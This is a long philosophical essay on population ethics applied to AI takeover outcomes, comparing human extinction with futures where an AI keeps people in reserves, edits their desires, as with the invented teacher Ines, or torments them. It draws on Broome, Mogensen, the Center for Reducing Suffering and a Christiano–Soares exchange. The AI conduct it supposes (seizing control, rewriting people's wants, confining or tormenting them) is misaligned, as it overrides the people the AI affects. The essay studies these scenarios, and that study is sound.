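Many people feel that adding a person to the world is usually neither good nor bad. In Jan Narveson's slogan, we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality. But almost everyone thinks it is bad to add a life full of suffering, and some think it is good to add an extremely happy one. Between these there seems to be a range of levels of wellbeing at which an extra life is neutral.

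Adding lives in that range cannot leave the world exactly as good as before. If extinction were exactly as good as a reserve at +3 and as a reserve with the same people at +1, the two reserves would be equally good. But everyone is better off in the first. Defenders of a range therefore say that a world with the extra lives is incommensurable with the world without them, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996), in *Quasi-orderings and population ethics*, developed principles of this kind, which leave some populations of different sizes unranked.

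In Thornley's formulation, one population is at least as good as another if it scores at least as high for every c in the range. The misconfigured minds example in the last section had ten billion people with an average welfare of 2.5. If the range runs from 0 to 4, their future scores +25 billion when c is 0 and −15 billion when c is 4, so it is neither better nor worse than extinction. If the range runs from 0 to 2, the lowest score is +5 billion and survival is better. When k is 1 and the other terms are zero, survival is better than extinction if average welfare is above the range, worse if below, and incommensurable if inside.

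Being incommensurable with extinction is different from being equally good. If a reserve where everyone lives at +2 were as good as extinction, raising everyone to +2.1 would make it better than extinction. But if the incommensurable range runs from 0 to 4, the improved reserve is better than the old one and still not better than extinction.

A range leads to what Broome calls greedy neutrality, in which supposedly neutral lives cancel out things that are clearly good or bad. Suppose an AI keeps only 100 million people, all at −20. With a range from 0 to 4, this future scores between −2 billion and −2.4 billion, so it is worse than extinction for every c. If the AI also creates ten billion people at +2, the score runs from +18 billion down to −22.4 billion, and the future no longer counts as worse than extinction, even though the suffering is the same and the extra lives were supposed to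 make no difference.

Broome's example is climate change, which will kill many people and also change the size of the population. If extra lives are neutral in this greedy way, the change in population would probably cancel out the badness of the deaths, and Broome would have to conclude that climate change is not bad. Broome finds this absurd and infers that there is at most one neutral level. Cullity reports that Broome compromises in *Weighing Lives* by letting the level be vague enough to soften the Repugnant Conclusion, but not so vague that the greediness becomes intolerable.

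Cullity also shows that the difficulty doesn't come from adding up welfare. Suppose that every level from 0 to 10 is neutral and that there are three possible futures, each with two survivors. In the first, Ada is at 10 and Ben at 1. In the second, Cy is at 10 and Ada at 1. In the third, Ben is at 10 and Cy at 1. Any two of these futures have one person in common, and the two lives they don't share should make no difference to which is better. The first future is then better than the second because Ada is better off in it, the second is better than the third because Cy is, and the third is better than the first because Ben is.

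Some philosophers accept greedy neutrality. *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (Rabinowicz 2009) defends the neutral range as one of incommensurability. Broome argues that the range must have vague edges and that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. Rabinowicz replies that this argument depends on a controversial principle about vagueness, which Broome has long defended without winning many followers. Rabinowicz also sees strong reason to start the range exactly at zero, because if it started higher, some lives that were good for the people living them would make the world worse.

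As Thornley describes the view, Johan Gustafsson also treats the range as one of personal value. Lives inside it are neither good nor bad for the people who live them, and any life that is good for the person living it improves the world. This avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. It also means that distorted survival would be incommensurable with extinction because the captives' lives were neither good nor bad for them, rather than because good lives had failed to count.

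Thornley objects that greediness remains wherever the range lies. If the range includes lives spent entirely in dreamless sleep, enough of them could stop a population of wonderful lives from being better than a population of awful ones. An AI could then create a paradise and cancel its value by adding sleepers. Thornley instead traces incommensurability to the trade-offs within lives. Often no exact amount of some good makes up for a given bad. A child, for example, may be unable to say exactly how much dessert would make up for a plate of peas. On this view, the comparison with extinction would be most uncertain for misconfigured minds with both intense joys and severe illness, because that trade-off is the hardest to judge.

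### What surveys find

Some researchers have tried to locate zero by asking people. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight estimates of the neutral point on a scale from 0 to 10. The neutral point here is a level of wellbeing at a given time, usually one at which living is no better than being dead, so it is closer to Broome's zero than to c.

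| What the study asked | Respondents | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|
| At which step of the ladder life is worse than dying | 70 in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| When life is no longer worth living | 79 in the UK | 1.26 |
| Time trade-offs | 75 in the UK | 2.00 |
| Which policies that save people from dying are better | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
| At which level they would prefer being alive to being dead | 35, probably in the UK | 2.49 |
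| Which policies that save people from non-existence are better | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.54 |
| Where satisfied and dissatisfied balance | 128 in the UK | 5.30 |
| Which level is minimally acceptable for living an extra year | 101, probably in the UK | 6.05 |

The estimates average 2.82, or 2.58 when weighted by sample size, but the weighted figure mostly reflects the two questions with 1,800 respondents. The wording of the question matters most. The figures of 1.26 and 5.30 come from a single pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on wellbeing. In *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, the institute cautions that the results are not definitive. But the four-point gap suggests that people can be quite dissatisfied with a life and still think it worth living.

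Such a gap can determine whether survival is better than extinction for the people alive today. Dupret and Plant estimate the value of extending a life by subtracting the neutral point from the person's wellbeing in each extra year and adding up the results. If a captive lives for another 30 years at a wellbeing of 4 out of 10, those years are worth about +82 with a neutral point of 1.26 and −39 with a neutral point of 5.30.

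Any particular number is also hard to defend on theoretical grounds. Putting the neutral point at 5, the seemingly natural middle of the scale, implies that extending the lives of the many people around the world who report less than 5 would be bad for them. Putting it at 0 implies that not even a life of constant agony could be bad, since nobody can report a lower number. Dupret and Plant suggest that the answer may depend on what wellbeing is. Someone who thinks it is happiness might set the neutral point at 5 on a happiness scale, while someone who thinks it is satisfaction with one's life might let each person decide where the point lies.

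The questions about dying and non-existence gave almost the same result, 2.39 and 2.54. If most people shared Benatar's view that a life must be better to be worth starting than to be worth continuing, we might expect a larger gap. But respondents may have barely understood what saving someone from non-existence meant, and the survey mixed several definitions of wellbeing.

Health economists use time trade-offs to measure how bad an illness is. In a typical study, respondents choose between ten years in poor health and fewer years in full health, and the more years they would give up, the worse the illness is rated. If they would rather die immediately than spend the ten years ill, the interviewer asks how many years of full health would have to follow the illness to make it worth enduring. The method gives such illnesses a value below zero, where zero is being dead. Respondents rate some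 severe conditions below zero, which supports the idea that a life can be worse than none for the person living it.

Dupret and Plant's table includes only one time trade-off study, which the UK Treasury's guidance cites for its neutral point of 2. They advise against relying on the study because the paper is unavailable, the sample was small and the method may not suit a wellbeing scale.

### From ordinary lives to distorted ones

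These results apply best to living people whose circumstances change only moderately, such as those in a comfortable reserve. Even for them the answers may be misleading. Someone who would rather live at 2 out of 10 than die may be hoping for better years, or may have children to raise. A permanent captive has less to hope for, and an AI could take over raising the children. The neutral point might therefore be higher for captives than for the people surveyed. Time trade-offs have a similar problem, because the years of illness end, often with a return to health.

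The exact threshold hardly matters for the sign flip, because people whom an AI is deliberately tormenting would be far below every estimate in the table, and probably below anything respondents had in mind when they chose a number near 0. The threshold matters most for misconfigured minds and mild captivity, where a difference of a point or two can change the ranking.

Surveys help much less with beings that the AI creates. Nearly all the questions ask when an existing person would be better off dead, but c depends on whether it is good to add someone new. Even an exact figure for Broome's zero would not settle whether c is zero, some higher level or a range. An AI could also create or edit people so that they answered 10 out of 10 whatever their lives were like, and whether to believe those answers depends on what makes a life good for the person living it.

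## How good an altered life is for the person living it

The three main theories of welfare described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* can imply very different conclusions about how good an edited person's life is. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

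For ordinary lives the three mostly agree, since people tend to want friends and to enjoy having them. An AI that could rewrite pleasures and desires directly would break that connection. Suppose it edits Ines, a forty-year-old teacher who wanted to finish a history of her town, watch her daughter grow up, and never be anybody's pet. After the edit she wants only to tend the AI's garden and thank the AI for it. She does both for another forty years, calm and cheerful, and doesn't miss the book or her daughter.

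### Pleasure

Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure mainly by its duration and intensity. By that measure Ines's forty years score well, and it makes no difference that an AI produced her cheerfulness. The endless best day scores even higher. If one such day is worth one unit of pleasure, eighty years of it are worth 29,200 units, and the total keeps rising as long as the day repeats.

A hedonist could still score Ines's life below zero if she is wrong about how she feels. *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble 2016) defends the view that a feeling is a pleasure because of what it is like to have it, rather than because the person likes it or wants it to go on. On the second view, an AI could turn a neutral sensation into a pleasure just by making Ines want it. Bramble also argues that people can misjudge their own feelings. In one example, from the philosopher Daniel Haybron,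 you stop noticing a refrigerator's whine until the compressor cuts out, and then discover that you have had a headache all along. If the AI's edit removed Ines's ability to notice distress but left the distress, her life would be bad even though she sincerely reported that it was wonderful.

The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. It could give you any experience you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back, and you would forget having plugged in. Nozick argued that if only the feel of a life mattered, plugging in would be at least as good for you as any alternative, and most people think it would not be. Many hedonists accept that plugging in would be best, and blame the feeling that it wouldn't be on fear of technology, disgust or a bias towards the way things are. Bramble doubts that these explanations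 are enough, and suggests that the machine might fail to supply the pleasures of love, because only people who really love us behave, over many years, in the ways that produce them.

People who refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine are comparing it with their own lives, but the comparison with extinction is between an altered life and no life. Someone who would never plug in might still choose the machine over death. Nozick's case is good evidence that something besides experience matters, but it does not show that a life in the machine falls below the neutral level.

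The endless best day scores much lower on Bramble's version of hedonism than on Bentham's. Bramble argues that a pleasure adds nothing in itself to a person's lifetime welfare unless it brings something qualitatively new into their life. This would explain why an imaginary man who spends many years in a pigsty enjoying only bodily pleasures seems no better off however long he lives. Repeated pleasures like a morning coffee are still useful because they refresh us for new ones, but the endless best day has no new ones to come. Its eighty years therefore still have positive value, but they are worth one unit instead of 29,200.

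*Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) poses a dilemma for this view. The view must treat repeated pains either the same way as repeated pleasures or differently, and treating them differently would be deeply implausible.

 

Suppose repeated pains still count but repeated pleasures do not. If the best day also includes a headache worth a tenth of a unit of pain, the headaches cancel the single unit of pleasure by the tenth day. After eighty years the total is −2,919, even though the person was glad of every day. If repeated pains stop counting as well, a life of eternal pleasure can be just as good for someone as a life of eternal suffering. That would also undermine the case against the sign flip, since a thousand years of the same torture would be no worse than the first session. Both results are hard to believe, so a hedonist has reason to return to Bentham's count or to say that repetition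 reduces a pleasure's value without removing it.

Most people would also get bored of the endless best day. Pereira and Timmerman's *The (un)desirability of immortality* examines Bernard Williams's argument that an immortal life would at best be one we have no reason to want, and at worst be bad for creatures like us. Williams's main worry was boredom. An AI that cared about enjoyment but not novelty could prevent boredom by erasing each day from people's memory or removing their capacity to be bored, but they would then be edited humans too.

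### Desires before and after

Desire theories seem to protect people from having someone else's idea of a good life forced on them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) traces part of their appeal to Peter Railton's requirement that what is good for a person must connect with what they would find "compelling or attractive", at least if they were rational and aware. A pleasant life that did not appeal to Ines would fail this requirement, but an AI can meet it by changing what she finds attractive.

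*The Desire Machine* describes an imaginary operation that makes you want everything that actually happens. Unlike the experience machine, it doesn't deceive you. All your desires would be satisfied and you would feel content, so desire theories and hedonism both imply that you should have the operation, even though you would become lethargic and lose all motivation to change anything.

Whether the operation is good for you depends on whether you judge it by the desires you have before it or after it. It looks bad by your earlier desires, because you will stop pursuing what you now want. But by the same reasoning, almost every change of desire looks bad, including a child's giving up the wish to be an astronaut. If you judge by your later desires, it is better to have desires that are easy to satisfy, and best to have ones the world has already satisfied, so this standard favours the operation.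 *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) raises the same problem for AI systems that can influence the preferences they serve. It notes that economists mostly avoided modelling such changes, partly because many believed that human preferences ultimately stay the same.

Ines's score depends on whether we judge her life by her earlier or her later desires. Her forty years are a success by her later desires, but by her earlier ones she has lost the three things she cared about most. If frustrated desires count against a life, her score by those earlier desires is below zero.

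In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist sides with the later desires. He argues that what counts is how you feel about a life while you are leading it, not how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. On this view, the horror the unedited Ines would have felt at the garden does not lower her score. Even if the earlier desires also counted, they might not lower it enough to matter. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that replaces a man's desires with others he will satisfy better. If only subjective wellbeing matters, and more of it over a lifetime is always better, he should take the pill, even if the frustration of his old desires is bad for him.

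One compromise is to accept changes that make a person's desires more coherent and reject sudden replacements. *The Desire Machine* objects that an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of a five-year-old's, yet growing up is not a mistake. A lack of coherence might also give Ines a reason to refuse the edit without making her life after it any worse. The paper instead weights each satisfied desire by how fitting it is, meaning how much its object deserves to be wanted. Ten satisfied desires weighted 0.1 each contribute 1, while four weighted 0.8 each contribute 3.2, so an unedited life with many disappointments can be better than an edited one.

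But whether a desire is fitting depends partly on who has it. Wanting dog food is fitting for a dog but not for a person. An AI that changed Ines enough might turn her into a being for whom wanting to tend the garden is fitting, and her score would go back up.

The choice between earlier and later desires arises only for people who had a life before the edit, because someone the AI creates already loving the garden has no earlier desires.

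### Lists of goods and bads

Pummer (2017) lists freedom, moral virtue and the appreciation of true beauty among the typical entries on an objective list. Ines may appreciate the garden's beauty, and many lists also include pleasure. But she has lost her freedom, her work and her relationship with her daughter, and on objective list theories these losses are bad for her even though she does not mind them.

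Missing goods can lower a life's score towards zero, but the score can fall below zero only if the list includes things that are bad in themselves, such as servility or estrangement from one's child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have mostly discussed goods and have only recently become more interested in bads.

The table gives invented scores for Ines's forty years after the edit. Zero means the years are no better or worse for her than being dead.

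| How her life is scored | Score |
|---|---|
| Pleasure, if she is as cheerful as she seems | +4 |
| Pleasure, if she has distress she cannot notice | −2 |
| Desires after the edit | +4 |
| Desires after the edit, weighted 0.1 for fittingness | +0.4 |
| Desires before the edit, with frustration counting against her | −4 |
| Objective list with goods only | +1 |
| Objective list with goods and bads | −3 |

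A future with a billion people like Ines could therefore score anywhere from −4 billion to +4 billion. A negative score requires hidden distress, frustrated earlier desires that still count, or things that are bad for her even though she doesn't mind them. Someone could believe that the edit made her life worse without giving it a negative score.

### Wants that come from the provider

In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published 1983), Jon Elster calls wants that adjust in this way adaptive preferences. The fox thinks the grapes are sour because it expects to go without them, so its preferences can hardly justify an allocation that leaves it without them.

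The argument seems to apply even more strongly to edited humans, because the AI chooses both what Ines wants and what she gets, whereas Elster was writing about adjustments that nobody intends. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes satisfying a preference that an AI has induced from the flourishing of someone whose commitments are informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. It also takes into account whether people can refuse or leave. Ines can do neither, and it would not occur to her to try.

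Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Bruckner distinguishes good adaptive preferences from bad ones by how the person herself appraises them. If a climber loses the use of her legs, takes up painting and is glad of it on reflection, she has adapted to what is possible, and it would be insulting to tell her that her satisfaction does not count. But Ines would also pass this test, because an AI that can change what she wants can also change how she appraises it. To rule her out, the appraisal would have to come from a mind the AI had not altered, such as her earlier self.

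Elster's argument is about what can justify an allocation, but an outcome can be good for someone without being justified. Parents who raise a child to love the family business can't use the child's eagerness to prove they chose well, but that eagerness may still make the child's working life better. Similarly, Ines's gratitude doesn't excuse the edit, but her years in the garden could still be good for her. The origin of her wants is a strong reason to distrust the AI, but it is weaker evidence that her life has negative value for her.

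### What a kind AI would do

In an exchange later reposted in a LessWrong thread, the AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued about how an AI's kindness might affect people. Christiano pointed out that humans care at least a little about weaker creatures getting what they want, and thought that an AI might too. Soares accepted that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on existing people's preferences in precisely the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But there are many ways to satisfy a preference, and Soares expected most of them to go wrong. For example, it is unclear whether an AI that wants to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

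Soares mainly pictured creatures without very consistent preferences who "endorse each step of the chain" and end up somewhere they would not have endorsed at the start. Soares doubted that even humans would do better, since if we met young aliens, we would probably teach them the meaning of friendship instead of giving them what they wanted. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a similar future, in which an AI lets humanity grow and change but steers the changes according to its own strange preferences.

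Christiano replied that kind people ordinarily consult the creatures they help and try something else if those creatures really dislike the help. Christiano thought some utilitarians might help people in a way that most would consider as bad as murder, but that this is unusual. Respecting people's preferences normally includes respecting their autonomy, and someone can avoid doing what people consider as bad as death without a perfect account of what they would want on ideal reflection.

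Consulting people would stop the AI from making edits they reject, but it would not stop Soares's chain, in which each edit makes the next one attractive. Whether the end of the chain is worse than extinction depends partly on whether people suffer. If they end up "unrecognizable and broken", as Soares feared, and suffer for it, all three kinds of theory count against the result. If they end up unrecognizable and content, their lives could be bad overall only by the standard of their original desires or a list of bads. Soares became somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would warp existing humans instead of killing them.

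Oliver Habryka doubted that an AI's kindness would be directed at actual humans. An AI that cared about something humanlike might care most about an idealised version of it, which Habryka compared to a superstimulus, an exaggerated form of whatever normally triggers a response. For a language model, this might be a mind far better than ours at producing internet text, though Habryka called that example very speculative. Few such beings would count as human by Habryka's standards. If the AI replaced us with them, everyone alive today would die, as in clean extinction. The two outcomes would differ only in the welfare of the replacements, if they felt anything.

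### A utopia with compulsory gratitude

The same disagreement came up in 2026 over humans who control an AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people already alive and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In the LessWrong comments on the paper, a user called cousin_it objected that Bostrom had left out futures worse than everyone's death, such as a near miss in which the AI obeys a few powerful people, who keep everyone else in inescapable servitude.

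Another commenter, who expected the powerful to be mostly selfish rather than sadistic, imagined a "luxury post-scarcity utopia" whose ruler has brainwashed everyone into expressing gratitude for eternal life. The commenter thought this was not ideal but arguably vastly better than a world like ours, with its death and suffering. In reply, cousin_it raised the possibility of forced wars, selective breeding and minds altered to resemble the house elves in Harry Potter, and expected any world where some people have "root-level power" over many others to be dark.

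Much of this disagreement is about how rulers would behave, since someone who loves the grateful utopia can still hate the forced wars. The house elves are different, because most of them are happy to serve, much like the grateful citizens. The person describing the elves does not think their happiness makes up for their servitude.

The utopia's value also depends on what the brainwashing does. *AI Wellbeing* cites Chris Heathwood's argument that being genuinely attracted to something contributes to welfare, while merely being disposed to act as if you were does not. If the brainwashing only makes the citizens say thank you, their gratitude adds nothing to their lives, but it may do them little harm if they are otherwise free to live as they like. If it has changed what they care about, they are in the same position as Ines. The optimistic commenter was comparing the utopia with life today.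 Ranking it above extinction is a much weaker claim, which even someone who thinks today's world is far better could accept.

### Whether the edited person is the same person

All of Ines's scores apply only if she is still alive after the AI's edit. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes L. A. Paul's definition of a personally transformative experience as one that changes your point of view enough to revise your core preferences or how you experience being yourself. Becoming a parent might do this, and we do not think new parents have died. The AI's edit also meets the definition, but it removes, all at once, almost everything Ines cared about.

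Ines survives the edit if a person survives as long as their living body does, but she may not if survival depends on memory and character. Soares noted that most people would count it as death if an AI destroyed their bodies and later ran a stored copy of their brains, perhaps altered beyond recognition. Ines keeps her body and brain, so her case is less clear, but somebody who cares mainly about their attachments might see little difference between the two cases.

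If the edit kills Ines, she dies in both futures, since clean extinction kills her too, and the contented gardener is a new person. The critical level c cancels out for people who are alive when the AI takes over, so if Ines survives the edit, her forty years add 4 whatever c is. If the gardener is a new person, she adds 4 − c. When c is 5, that is −1, so the same cheerful years in the same garden would make the world worse.

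A critic who says that the edit killed Ines also has more trouble appealing to her earlier desires, because they would now be the desires of a dead person, and Bramble argues that nothing can harm us after we die. Van Gogh, for example, wanted people to appreciate his paintings, but their fame after his death does not make his life any less unfortunate. Anyone who rejects Bramble's argument can say that the gardener's life frustrates the dead woman's wishes. A critic who accepts it has to choose between saying that Ines died and saying that her years in the garden are bad for her.

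If the AI in the endless best day erases people's memories every night, each reset might end one person and begin another. Every life would then be wonderful but last only a day, which would put it below almost any positive c. A future that looked like endless happiness would add up to a growing loss.

An AI could also edit people slowly. If it changed Ines over thirty years, at about the pace of ordinary ageing, there would be no obvious moment at which she died, and each year she would remember the year before. A five-year-old becomes an adult with almost none of the same desires, and nobody thinks the child has been killed. Someone who still objected to the slow edit would have to object to the AI choosing what she became.

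## Weighing suffering against flourishing

Some lives in a distorted future might be wonderful and others terrible. Even if we knew exactly how good each one was for the person living it, we would still have to decide how many wonderful lives make up for a terrible one, or whether any number can.

### From equal weight to none

Classical utilitarians weigh happiness and suffering equally, so their suffering weight k is 1. Others give suffering a finite extra weight, such as k = 2 or k = 10. On a lexical threshold view, some suffering is so severe that no amount of welfare in other people's lives can make up for it. Classical negative utilitarians ignore happiness, so they think the best outcome is the one with the least suffering.

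The table applies these views to the earlier case of misconfigured minds, in which nine billion people have a lifetime welfare of +5 and one billion have −20, and to a reserve where everyone has +5. The neutral level, the agency loss and the special badness of extinction are all zero. When nobody falls below the threshold, the lexical views add up welfare with k = 1.

| View | Misconfigured minds | Reserve |
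|---|---|---|
| Equal weight, k = 1 | +25 billion, better than extinction | better than extinction |
| Finite weight, k = 2 | +5 billion, better | better |
| Finite weight, k = 3 | −15 billion, worse | better |
| Lexical threshold at −50 | +25 billion, better | better |
| Lexical threshold at −10 | worse, however many good lives there are | better |
| Classical negative utilitarianism | worse | worse if anyone ever suffers |

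The views disagree less about the reserve, because nobody there has a bad life overall. But a reserve that lasted for thousands of years would probably include somebody whose life fell below the threshold, perhaps because of a painful disease. The lexical view would then rank the whole reserve below extinction. Classical negative utilitarians count every moment of suffering, so they would rank it below extinction even if the only suffering were a toothache.

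*Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* points out that someone who holds a lexical view can believe that more happiness is better and still deny that it can outweigh extreme suffering.

### Mogensen's proof

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives the lexical threshold view from five premises that many people would accept individually. Mogensen does not endorse this view, and wants to find out what we would have to give up to avoid it.

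In the proof, a population is just a record of how many people live at each level of lifetime welfare, and zero is the level above which a life is worth living. Three of the premises concern comparisons in general:

- Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
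- Separability: adding the same people to both populations, or removing them from both, does not change which is better.

The fourth premise rejects the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. In the philosopher Tim Mulgan's version, a vast number of people whose lives are almost but not quite worth living would be worse than ten billion people living long lives of unrelieved agony. Many people find this very hard to believe. Mogensen's premise is that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of slightly bad ones.

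According to the fifth premise, adding enough bad lives to the world makes it worse overall, whatever good lives we add alongside them and even if each bad life is only slightly bad. The reasoning is that no lives are so valuable that we should accept unlimited numbers of bad lives for their sake.

The first half of the proof shows that one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose it were not. By completeness, one tortured life would then be at least as good as some number of slightly bad lives, say a million. By separability, we can add a second tortured life to both sides, so two tortured lives are at least as good as one tortured life plus a million slightly bad ones. Also by separability, replacing the tortured life in that mixed group with another million slightly bad lives does not make things better. By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good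 as two million slightly bad ones. Repeating these steps shows that ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as ten million billion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the fourth premise.

The second half adds the good lives. Let X be everyone who has lived by the time the AI takes over, Y any number of wonderful lives, T one tortured life, and nL some number n of slightly bad lives.

1. X is better than X + Y + nL for some n, because enough bad lives outweigh the good ones.
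2. nL is better than T, by the first half of the proof.
3. X + Y + nL is therefore better than X + Y + T, by separability.
4. X is therefore better than X + Y + T, by transitivity.

Clean extinction adds no more lives to the world. A future that adds one tortured life is worse than that, however many wonderful lives it also adds.

### What it costs to reject a premise

Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. Giving up separability would bring back the Egyptology objection to average utilitarianism.

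Completeness is easier to doubt, and anyone who thinks some futures are incommensurable with extinction has already rejected it. But rejecting it barely weakens the argument, because the other premises still imply that enough tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, make a future worse than extinction whatever else it contains. Ten billion may be a tiny share of all future lives, since Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people. If each had a one in a billion billion chance of a tortured life, we should expect ten billion such lives. Even one tortured life would prevent a future from being at least as good as extinction, so its defenders could say at most that neither is better.

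Someone who rejects the fourth premise can accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, as everyone who adds up welfare with a finite k already does. When k is 1, ten billion people at −100 score −1 trillion, and slightly more than ten trillion people at −0.1 score lower. Raising k doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies both sums. An AI that got happiness slightly wrong across a galaxy could therefore produce a worse outcome than one that tortured ten billion people. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson say they cannot see what is repugnant about the conclusion. Mogensen thinks the proof may be a reason to accept it and to judge the total view less harshly.

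One compromise is the view that ten billion tortured lives are neither worse nor better than a vast number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen shows that we must then give up completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be ranked as better, worse, or equally good, unless we deny that adding a bad life always makes the world worse. If we keep the other premises, the compromise also implies that the instant end of all sentient life would not be worse than a blissful future with enough tortured lives in it. Most people who dislike the lexical view would also dislike this implication.

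The last option is to deny that enough bad lives always outweigh good ones. Nebel develops a theory that allows this by giving each life two scores instead of one. In Mogensen's simplified account of such theories, the first score measures what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second measures more trivial goods and bads. A difference in the first score takes priority over the second. Suppose an excellent life scores (5, 10) and a slightly bad one scores (0, −1). One excellent life plus a billion slightly bad ones adds up to about (5, −1 billion), which is still better than extinction's (0, 0).

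An AI that kept humans in a reserve, as we keep pandas, might keep their ecosystem too, and Mogensen finds it disturbingly plausible that most wild animals have bad lives. A cod can produce a million or more offspring, nearly all of which die young. If enough bad lives always outweigh good ones, the fish could make the reserve worse than extinction. The fish could not do so on the theory with two scores, provided that their brief lives are only slightly bad and some of the humans' lives are excellent.

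The theory helps less with misconfigured minds. Severe, permanent mental illness surely damages what is deep and important in a life, so it would lower the first score. We would then again have to weigh deep goods against deep bads, and nothing in the theory's structure ranks a billion ruined lives against nine billion good ones.

### A flourishing future fails the same test

On the lexical threshold view, one tortured life outweighs any amount of good. A flourishing civilization under a perfectly aligned AI is then also worse than extinction if even one of its citizens has such a life, so the view's verdict does not apply only to near misses. Its supporters can still rank a near miss below a flourishing future, since the near miss would probably contain more tortured lives, but they would have to rank both below extinction.

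Critics have long made a similar objection to negative utilitarianism, which Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, calls the most common argument against the view. R. N. Smart, who named negative utilitarianism in 1958, argued that someone who only wanted to minimize suffering should support destroying the world, even violently, because everyday life contains far more suffering than its destruction would cause. As Ord recounts, Smart was responding to Karl Popper, who answered that "minimize suffering" was only one of three rules of thumb for public policy.

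One of Mogensen's two ways to soften the objection is to set the threshold so low that we can reasonably doubt whether anyone will ever live such a life. An ordinary flourishing future, and probably one of misconfigured minds, would then avoid the lexical verdict. A sign flip would not, because an AI that sought out whatever humans value least could make lives almost arbitrarily bad. A low threshold therefore makes the view much better at distinguishing between AI outcomes. But a sign flip that torments everyone is also worse than extinction on the equal-weight view, so the low threshold would matter only if a sign flip affected a few people while huge numbers of others flourished.

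The other reply is that the view only ranks outcomes and does not tell us what to do. Someone could accept the ranking and still have strong reasons to preserve humanity, of the kind that the philosophers Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick have defended. Those reasons would affect whether we should risk a near miss, but the view would still rank the flourishing future below extinction.

The Center for Reducing Suffering thinks the objection is weaker than Mogensen suggests. Its *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* notes that the lexical view compares tortured lives only with good ones, not with other bad things such as murder or the violation of rights. Someone could hold that killing everyone is comparably bad to many tortured lives, and so rank a nearly perfect future above violent extinction. The same person might not object if everyone freely chose to have no more children.

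Clean extinction is quick, but it still kills everyone alive, so this reply applies to it. However, an AI could create far more tortured lives than there are people to kill, and if it created enough of them, extinction would again be the better outcome.

The Center also argues that someone who accepts the lexical view may expect humanity to abolish extreme suffering, reduce it among wild animals, or cause less of it than an alien civilization would in humanity's place. Extinction could then be worse than survival even if only extreme suffering counted. This is a reason to hope for an aligned AI, but it gives little reason to hope for a distorted survival, in which the AI decides whether anyone abolishes suffering.

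### Omelas

Some philosophers defend the lexical view by appealing to cases. Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" describes a joyful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a filthy room, starved and alone. Most citizens come to accept this, but a few leave. Many readers sympathize with those who leave, which may suggest that no amount of joy can make up for the child's misery.

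Mogensen thinks the story is better evidence about wrongdoing than about the value of outcomes. The city uses the child, and people who leave are refusing to be complicit. Leaving does not help the child, so it makes little sense as an attempt to improve the world. Mogensen then imagines that the child lives in a far-off country. The city does not depend on the child's suffering, but ending it would require destroying the city. In that version, Mogensen no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving the child to suffer.

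The Center replies that the child's misery, though horrific, is mild compared with how bad suffering can get, so a lexical threshold could lie well below it. It adds that Mogensen's version involves destroying something that already exists, which may bias us towards the status quo. A fairer test would be whether to create the city and the child together, starting from an empty world.

That is close to the choice between clean extinction and a future of newly created minds. The Center's version is therefore the better test for those minds, while Mogensen's is better for people alive at the takeover, since extinction would end lives already under way.

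### Objections to extra weight

Ord argues against classical negative utilitarianism by imagining a utopia without suffering, where some threat will destroy nearly all happiness and leave people with only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. Negative utilitarians would not care whether this happened, since neither outcome contains suffering. Ord also criticizes the view that happiness counts but can never outweigh any suffering, however small. If one person in the utopia pricked a thumb while smelling a rose, on this view it would be better to reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes to prevent the pinprick, even though the person thought the smell was well worth the pain.

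Ord's broadest objection is that giving suffering extra weight can make everyone worse off. People accept some suffering for greater happiness, as when they run for the bus to catch the start of a play, and their lives go better for it. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the exchange scores 10 − 50 = −40, which implies that we should stop them.

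The model avoids this because its k applies to whole lives, but the same problem arises when people take risks. Suppose ten billion people who would otherwise live at 0 are each offered an even chance of +10 or −6. The gamble has an expected value of +2 for each person. With k at 2, the five billion winners add 50 billion and the five billion losers subtract 60 billion, so the total falls even though everyone had reason to accept the gamble.

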